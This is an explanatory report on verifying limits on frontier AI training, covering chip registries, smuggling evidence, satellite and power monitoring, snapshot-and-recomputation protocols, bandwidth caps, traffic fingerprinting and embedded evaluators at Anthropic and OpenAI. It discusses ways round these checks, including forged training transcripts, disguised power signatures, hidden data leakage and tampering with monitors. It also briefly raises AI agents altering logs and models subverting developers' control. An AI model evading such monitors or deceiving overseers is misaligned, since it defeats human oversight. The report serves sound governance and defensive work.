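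Even if tracking works, the bill would do little to find a secret project in the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad. It gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, which "periodic" audits would satisfy. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that an owner could move chips before a predictable visit. That seems right, since regular inspections at declared sites have the same weakness.

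A developer that rents its chips could be found through its cloud provider, which knows who pays, how many chips the customer reserves and for how long. If the law required providers to verify customers' identities and report large orders, officials could learn of a training run before it started. Koonin's developer with a cloud account would then be one of the easier ones to find. But a customer could divide its work among several providers, or the provider might itself be part of the project. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer checks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme of this kind, the US government cannot know how Chinese customers use American chips. Those customers can generally rent chips legally in data centres outside China, so a smuggling investigation would not reveal that use.

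### What smuggling reveals about chip counts

Export controls are the best available test of whether a government can track chips. Smugglers have been trying to get advanced chips into China since the United States restricted their export in October 2022.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the computing power in China. It is also more than six times the 100,000 chips in the example above, but those 660,000 are split among many buyers.

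Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many each one sells. The two methods agree reasonably well, with central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. But the calculation from known cases depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI assumed 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

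Prosecutors have uncovered some alleged smuggling of servers to China, but slowly. Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, allegedly shipped servers worth $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. A grand jury indicted him at the end of September 2026, at least 21 months after the last shipment. In a larger case, prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $510 million, which reached China in April and May 2025. They charged the company's co-founder in March 2026, ten or eleven months later. He has pleaded not guilty.

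Governments can act before they bring charges. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department stopped Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before the indictment. The time from shipment to charge therefore overstates how long officials took to become suspicious, and prosecutors may delay charges to gather evidence.

Still, these delays are too long for a fast AI project. Suppose a secret project installed its chips in 122 days, as fast as xAI says it built Colossus, and then began the 29-day run from the earlier example, in which officials had to notice within 18 days. If possessing unregistered chips were illegal, officials would have 140 days from the start of installation. The Supermicro charges would have come at least about five months too late, and the charges against Lui more than a year too late.

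Some of the evidence existed much earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment cites bank records, a $7.6 million purchase order and a packing list for 27 servers bound for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Purchase and payment records can reveal a project before its chips arrive, but only if somebody compares them. A false customer with plausible paperwork still looks real until an investigator visits.

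Trade statistics contain similar clues. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The discrepancy is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI published this comparison only in September 2026, but analysts could make one every month if customs agencies shared their data promptly.

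Chipmakers' employees can also make a count of chips inaccurate. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers, and described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure. If the allegations are true, a registry that relies on a manufacturer's records would need outside auditors to guard against such employees.

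Chip smuggling is an imperfect test of a future registry. The buyers are in a country where selling the chips is legal and American officials cannot search the data centres, whereas police could search a secret site in California. But chips that stay in California never pass through customs, so investigators would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

### Looking for the building

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they have to get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a cluster of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

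Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which used 3.2 MW or less. This is one small test with public images, so it is weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. The owners of the data centres in the test had also not tried to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

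Satellites can observe a site during construction, months before training begins, without any government's permission. They cannot see which chips a building contains, and they would miss chips in an underground site or in a data centre that already serves another purpose. An aircraft can take more revealing pictures from closer range. This worked for the flight over xAI's turbines in Memphis, but its operators already knew where to look. A hostile government would not let such an aircraft in.

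Electricity records could reveal a site once its chips start running. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, but a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. An analyst with access to utilities' meter data could notice a new load within weeks. However, many innocent customers have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Smelters and paper mills also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States alone. Inspectors could therefore use unusual loads to choose sites to visit, but not to confirm that a site is an undeclared AI project.

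Smaller sites are even harder to find. One with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty of them could share the distributed run that Scher and Thiergart describe, and each would be smaller than the sites on which Clymer's classifier worked. A project that generated its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has about a hundred reactors, each producing tens or hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could power such a project secretly. They therefore recommend tracking chips first and data centres second.

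### Intelligence, and the value of several methods

Intelligence agencies can look for a secret project's people instead of its hardware. The project has to recruit researchers and communicate with them, so agencies can intercept messages or persuade a staff member to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as a covert project and wait for researchers or chip owners to offer their services. These methods can uncover a project before it buys any chips, but they can also take decades to find one, and they tend to miss small groups whose members trust one another.

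No single method is reliable enough, so most proposals combine several. Suppose, to take invented figures, satellites have a 30% chance of finding a given project in a year, electricity records 40%, and intelligence 50%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%.

The methods are probably not independent, because a developer that hides its building from satellites is likely to hide its electricity use too. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with detection chances of 55%, 70% and 85%, and the other half are careful, with chances of 5%, 10% and 15%. The methods' average chances are still 30%, 40% and 50%, but together they find 98% of the careless projects and only 27% of the careful ones, for an average of 63%. At worst, satellites and electricity records would find only projects that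 intelligence also finds, and the combined chance would be 50%. If each method instead tended to find projects that the others missed, the combined chance would be higher than the 79% for independent methods.

A regulator should prefer detection methods that fail for different reasons. Adding aerial photos to satellite images helps less than their separate success rates suggest, because both show only the outside of a building, and the same disguise could fool both. Chip sales records would add more, since disguising a building doesn't change them.

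A yearly figure can also overstate the chance of finding a secret project in time. If the chance of detection is spread evenly over time, 79% a year becomes about 45% in the 140 days from the start of installation, and only about 7% in the first 18 days of a training run. Most of the opportunity to find a secret project therefore comes before it starts training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 45% of undeclared projects, a rational violator would build an undeclared one, so spending more on declared sites would achieve little. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, three of which rely on people, with satellite images only as a supplement. Their scheme covers only projects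 that use thousands of chips for several months. They doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely as chips and methods improve, but it might give governments time to prepare defences.

### Three weapons programmes that stayed hidden

Koonin concedes that nuclear inspection is imperfect, since Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time. The history of secret weapons programmes shows that large projects do not always come to light quickly, even when they leave physical traces.

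The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the convention provided no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged the violations in 1992.

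Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium in the early 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings at the same complex. The effort remained largely hidden for about nine years. It was exposed because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections, and because a defector described its enrichment equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

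Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public sooner. An exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002, about two years after construction began, and American intelligence had reportedly been watching it already. But Iran had been working on centrifuges, the machines it planned to install there, since the 1980s, and had kept that work largely secret for over fifteen years. Iran claimed that it had not yet had to declare Natanz, because its agreement with the IAEA required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. If an AI law had a similar gap, a developer could legally build a data centre without declaring it and claim that it did not have to report until the first training run.

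People played a decisive part in all three exposures, through defections, military defeat or political opposition. However, three famous cases are a poor sample because they exclude any programme that was never discovered.

A secret AI project differs from these earlier cases in ways that would make it both easier and harder to catch in time. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, but a secret frontier AI project would need chips such as H100s, which come through a supply chain that others can watch. A company in a democracy would also find it harder than the Soviet state to stop its employees from talking. In the nuclear cases, late detection still left other governments time to respond, because Iraq had no bomb after nine years and Natanz had not enriched any uranium when the exiles revealed it. But an AI project that took 122 days to install its chips and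 29 days to train a model would be finished in about a fifth of the time that Natanz stayed hidden.

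## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Iraqi scientists did some of their secret uranium enrichment work at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. A developer could similarly try to train a forbidden model in a registered data centre. The regulator would know where the chips are and who owns them, but the building would look the same from outside whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, run permitted experiments or train the forbidden model.

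Inspectors could find out what a data centre is used for by reading everything on its machines, but the owner has good reasons to refuse. The machines may hold a frontier model's weights, which are worth stealing, as well as trade secrets in the training data and code, and customers' private conversations. Most research on the problem therefore looks for ways to confirm how a data centre has been used while revealing almost nothing else.

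### Snapshots, records and recomputation

Shavit (2023) proposed a method that many later designs draw on, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Shavit assumes that the developer wants to cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory, and these numbers change with every step. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software would pause it, copy the weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, which anyone with the file can recalculate but nobody can use to work out the file. The inspector would get the hash, and the owner would keep the weights. The moments have to be random because otherwise the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

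The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the training data in the order they were used, the run's settings, and versions of the model saved during training. At first, inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript. They then choose chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the snapshot hashes stored on them. The developer has to supply a transcript that explains each snapshot they find.

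Shavit proposes testing a transcript by repeating only parts of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. The inspector does this on a small "trusted cluster" that has no outside connection. The inspector picks a few pairs of consecutive saved versions, starts from the earlier one in each pair, runs the recorded data through it and compares the result with the later one. The two should match closely but not exactly, because the hardware introduces small random errors. The cluster then checks whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on total computation, and reports the answer without revealing the data.

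A later paper, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), refines the recomputation with a protocol for customers who want to check the work of a company that trains or runs a model for them. The protocol divides the work into blocks that separate machines can check at the same time, so checking a long run need not take long.

### How many chips to check

Suppose 1% of a site's chips take part in a forbidden run and inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that none of the 300 took part is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of checking at least one that did. The number they need to check depends mainly on the share of chips in the run, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If only 0.1% took part, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

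A chip is also useless as evidence if it took no snapshot during the run. At an average of one every ten days, about 5% of chips would take none in 29 days. The general formula is

chance of finding evidence = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the run × chance that a chip took a snapshot)^number checked

With 300 chips, this correction lowers the result only from 95% to 94%.

A developer using 1 per cent of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 1,000 chips and would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. To finish in 29 days, it would have to use the whole site, and almost any chip would then contain evidence. Checking three chips on the tenth day would give a 95% chance of finding a snapshot. Sampling therefore works best against large, fast runs, which leave officials the least time.

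Checking works much less well when the compute limit is low. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 60 checks a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require 24,000. He also estimates that 232 inspectors could check a world stock of 10 million chips for runs of about 10^25 FLOP, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA employed in 2021. The world now has about 20 million leading chips, which would require twice as many inspectors on the same assumptions.

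These figures are less useful for an intelligence explosion. Shavit's calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because under a simple cap, a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation. It also aims to catch those runs within a month after they end. A regulator with 18 days to notice a run would have to set a lower threshold and take samples continuously, as Shavit suggests. A licensing rule would help here, as it does with inspections.

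### What has to hold for the check to recognise a violation

The 95% is the chance of selecting a chip that took part. Recognising what that chip did is harder, even if the register is complete.

The chip's own record has to be accurate. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat the chip's security, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the logging software to distinguish it from AI training, so he concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. If a site with 100,000 chips exempted 10% of them, the exempt chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 289 days without leaving a snapshot.

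The scheme also works only if the developer cannot forge a transcript, and this is its least secure part. Researchers have fooled earlier methods that check training by recomputing part of it. Shavit's scheme faces a harder problem, because a cheating developer knows the true history of its model and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the run. If recomputation exposed a forgery only half the time, the chance of recognising the violation would fall from 95% to less than 50%. Checking more chips would not help much, because they would all lead to the same forged transcript.

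One remedy is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This works for a fixed collection of text, but in reinforcement learning the model often generates its own training data as it trains, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a large part of frontier training.

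### Moving the checks off the chip

Shavit's method relies on the inspected chip to record evidence of how it was used. Baker and colleagues think this approach could reveal the most in principle, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough, because chipmakers usually put performance ahead of security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers generally cannot repair flaws in hardware they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

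Two of their three technical layers therefore use separate devices that owners could add to existing machines. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors measure physical signs such as power use. If a data centre secretly trained a model alongside its declared work, that work would seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips would use more power than it required.

Such measurements always leave a margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin could conceal the work of 5,000. Those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the American states' threshold, but less than six days to reach 10^24, the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty. The same method could therefore be good enough to enforce the states' threshold but nearly useless for enforcing the treaty's limit.

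*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the recomputation in a neutral data centre that rival states would build, guard and inspect together. Each state's own data centres would produce hashes of their code, data and results. They could do this with new devices in the network or with confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets an agreed program process secret data and reveal only the result. A data centre's owner would later bring the original files to the neutral site. If the files matched the hashes, agreed programs would test them against the rules without revealing either state's secrets to the other.

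Harack and Trager's team judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They think separate devices might take only several months to design and install, whereas a new feature inside AI chips would take years to spread. However, they still list a plan for building the neutral data centre as research to be done. Of the work Baker and colleagues describe, the closest to a trial is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. Testing one model with willing partners is far from checking all of a hostile state's computation.

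### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart, in their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". They see particular promise in the cruder measure of limiting how much data can travel between groups of chips. Copies of a model must constantly exchange updates to their weights when they train together, but they hardly need to communicate with each other when they serve customers. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to everything else, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

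Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested their proposed limit of one megabyte a second on traffic between two servers, each with two older Nvidia chips. Training sent roughly 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images reached 700 kilobytes a second, still under the limit. But loading the model at the start exceeded it, so even an honest operator would need an exception.

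Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested a training method that exchanges updates much less often, which cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, sending this would take about 28 hours, compared with nearly four months for the ordinary method. They conclude that the limit still held against this method, but the change in software weakened it by a factor of about 100. Their monitor also ran as a program on the operator's own servers, so a dishonest operator might alter it.

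### Power as evidence of training

Training also tends to make a site's electricity use rise and fall in a regular pattern, because the chips perform each step together. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single H200, a successor to the H100, with a probe that took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo then disguised training in four ways. For three of them, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training, even though its training data contained no examples of that disguise.

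Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a whole data centre's power use, though only in simulation. Two meter readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises worked, and at its strongest it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Watching for a full day still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

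In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same held at the frontier, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, which would give officials much more time. False alarms would still be a nuisance, because the day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A regulator that applied it daily to 500 sites would get a false alarm about every two days.

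These are good results for cheap equipment, but the researchers devised the disguises themselves, and a state could spend years developing better ones. The power readings also show only that a site is training something. That is enough to establish a violation if the owner has declared that the site only serves customers, but if the site has permission to train, the readings don't reveal whether the model is the permitted one.

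### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get evidence about the content of a data centre's work. A gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the original data in a secure facility and show that the declared work accounts for it. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 of these checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

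The most original part of the design is how it handles distrust between the owner and the inspector. The inspector's device might spy on the owner, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner an exact copy of everything the device sends. The owner can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The gateway also substitutes random numbers for parts of the traffic that could hide a message. Both sides contribute to these numbers, so neither can control them.

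So far the researchers have tested only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

They also estimate how much information could still leak out. AI models' answers vary slightly in ways that recomputation cannot fully reproduce, and an owner could hide information in that variation. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Methods that make a model's answers exactly reproducible could prevent most of this leakage.

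However, the gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from getting out, and the work itself can continue. This is a serious limitation for preventing an intelligence explosion, because a model can design its successor without any results leaving the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues recommend adding taps on the links inside the cluster, but nobody has settled how to build these at scale. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, such as whether the optical signal would need amplification after splitting.

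*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya 2026), a working draft for MIRI, describes a system that combines taps with recomputation of random samples. Each side would supply its own computers for the recomputation and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the ceiling would be $300 million, or ideally $30 million.

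| Method | What the parties must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and recomputation | The chip's logging software, and the cluster that repeats the work | No secure way yet to rule out forged transcripts; many chips lack the features |
| Neutral data centre | Joint control of the building and its computers | Years away; related technology used in a small pilot |
| Bandwidth limits | That the monitor covers every link and reports honestly | Prototype on four chips |
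| Power readings | The sensor and its wiring | Laboratory test on one chip; simulation of whole sites |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Guards who ensure that no other connection exists | Design and software simulation |

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two groups with prototypes of physical taps. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company Lucid Computing says that scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators is unsolved and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Lucid Computing has no reason to exaggerate these problems, since it has a product to promote.

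### A company at home and a rival abroad

Most of these designs assume the worst case, in which a government, its AI companies and perhaps its chipmakers all conspire against the inspector. A domestic regulator faces an easier problem. If the legislature gives it the power, it can order a company to keep transcripts, install meters and show its code, and treat refusal as a violation. It can recompute parts of a run in its own secure laboratory instead of negotiating over a neutral one. The chipmaker is also more likely to help the regulator than help one customer cheat.

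Access to the code also improves the technical checks. Scher and Thiergart point out that even temporary access would give inspectors correctly labelled examples of a site's own work, which would make its power readings easier to interpret. Simpler tools may then be enough. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report, and its test set includes 59 disguised training jobs. A regulator could demand such readings now, although they would come from the company's own machines. Human inspectors can replace some of the technology. But the main duties in the three American state laws do not include transcripts, meters or recomputation, so legislators would have to add them.

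Nobody can compel a rival state in the same way. It can refuse to admit inspectors, or expel them when they get close to something. The methods that need the least trust are therefore the most valuable between states, even though they are the least finished. They would still be useful if a state stopped cooperating, because the other side would no longer receive hashes or meter readings and would know at once that something was wrong.

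### Ways round the checks

A developer could spread a forbidden run over many sites or companies. If the run uses half of a company's chips, a random sample of four of them has a 94% chance of including at least one used in the run, but the chance falls to 4% if the run uses only 1% of the company's chips. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as a single owner. If fifty equally large companies each contributed 1% of their chips, sampling four from each would give an 87% chance of including at least one used in the run. This works only if all fifty companies are in the scheme, which is much harder to arrange when they are in different countries.

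Research done by finished models is harder to detect. If a company had a hundred thousand copies of a permitted model working on better training methods, its power use and network traffic would look much like those of a company serving customers. Reinforcement learning also partly resembles serving customers, since the model spends much of its time producing attempts rather than updating its weights. Cankaya argues in a working draft that checks on total training computation, or on the split between training and serving, therefore reveal too little, and calls for evidence that identifies every piece of work a model does.

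Inspectors would then need a rule for deciding which research is dangerous, which no instrument can provide. A narrower rule might be more practical. Amodo, the engineering firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building tools to check, for example, whether the model a company uses for internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Inspectors would only have to identify the model, not judge what it was working on. But this would not limit how much research an approved model did.

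A well-resourced owner could also tamper with the equipment. Cankaya notes that a state could practise in secret on copies of it until an attack worked reliably. The defence is to guard the devices continuously, open some of the devices at random and use several methods that an attacker would have to defeat at the same time.

Even then, an alarm may not prove cheating. A mismatched hash could also result from a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that altered one bit in memory. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest check in a million failed, inspectors would get several false alarms daily, and a cheating state could dismiss a real alarm as another malfunction. Under the draft, both sides would agree in advance on stages of investigation, each requiring more disclosure than the last. At some stage, somebody will have to examine the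 machines and question the people who run them.

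## Inspectors, auditors and employees inside the company

Employees also know things that meters can't record. An engineer might find a way to train the same model with a third of the computation, or a research team might hand most of its work to an unreleased model. Neither change would require more chips, and the evidence would be in code, experiment logs and conversations between colleagues.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation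 was not the cause. Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, and an inspector who counted every chip in its data centres would have had no reason to suspect that progress had accelerated.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the change.

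Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone without access to the private version could not have raised that doubt with the same evidence.

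### Audits, embedded evaluators and whole-lab inspection

A periodic audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, is the most familiar way to get this access. Auditors start from what the company promised, so their work may not cover a dangerous project left out of its safety framework.

An embedded evaluator works in an AI company's offices while the company trains and uses its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because a model can do serious damage during internal deployment. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, came from a much earlier stage of development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants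 to do this work itself, but its argument fits what happened at Hugging Face.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors to their leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk round offices and data centres, question employees, and read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. To look for an intelligence explosion, they would first check whether the jobs using the most computation were research into more capable AI. They could also measure how much computation the company's own models were using and how long AI agents worked without supervision.

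The staffing and costs below are illustrations, assuming $400,000 a year for each person.

| | Annual audit | Embedded evaluators | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Read documents and interview staff about past conduct | Use internal models and tools, talk to staff, publish findings | Enter any site, question anyone, read all messages, code and logs |
| Staff | 10 people for eight weeks | 6 people all year | 100 people all year |
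| Yearly cost | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $40 million |
| Independence | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, though a law can forbid other financial ties | The company chooses the evaluators and negotiates their terms | A government appoints the inspectors |
| Risk of leaking secrets | Low, because auditors see selected records for a short time | Moderate, because evaluators see unreleased models | High, especially if the inspectors work for a rival state |

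Even the most expensive of these would cost Anthropic less than it brings in every eight hours at its May 2026 revenue rate. Money is therefore a minor obstacle compared with secrecy and the shortage of people who understand frontier AI but don't work for a developer.

Nobody has tried to catch forbidden training runs in this way at an AI company, so AI Frontiers is too optimistic in saying that it "may be largely trivial". People who know that inspectors read their messages can talk in person or use private phones, much as authors suing Meta allege that its staff avoided company servers. But a forbidden training run would still need code and a great deal of computation, so the work would be harder to hide than the intentions behind it. Inspectors who rely on a company's logs also have to trust that its AI agents haven't altered them.

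AI Frontiers argues that the companies' secrets are already easy to steal, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign states can bribe insiders or break into computers. This is a fair description of current security, but an inspector with permission to read everything would learn more than most spies. If an inspector revealed to a rival state how to train dangerous models with far less computation, that could speed up the race the inspections were meant to slow. A domestic regulator could inspect whole labs with much less of this risk, and AI Frontiers expects that a country could introduce such inspections quickly after a political shock.

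### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI since September 2026

Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted text.

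Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had written an open letter opposing this kind of arrangement.

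METR's eleven-week study began before the pledge and was separate from it, but it is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn with good access. According to Bot Mutiny, the study took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. The team found that the company's AI development had accelerated, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report had understated this.

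However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining the speed-up in detail would give other developers "a roadmap". This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy.

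Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. An inspector looking for an intelligence explosion would very much want to know this split. METR published its findings 85 days after starting work, nearly three times the length of the 29-day run in earlier examples, though METR's staff presumably knew the main facts before the public did.

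OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the four can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

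Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

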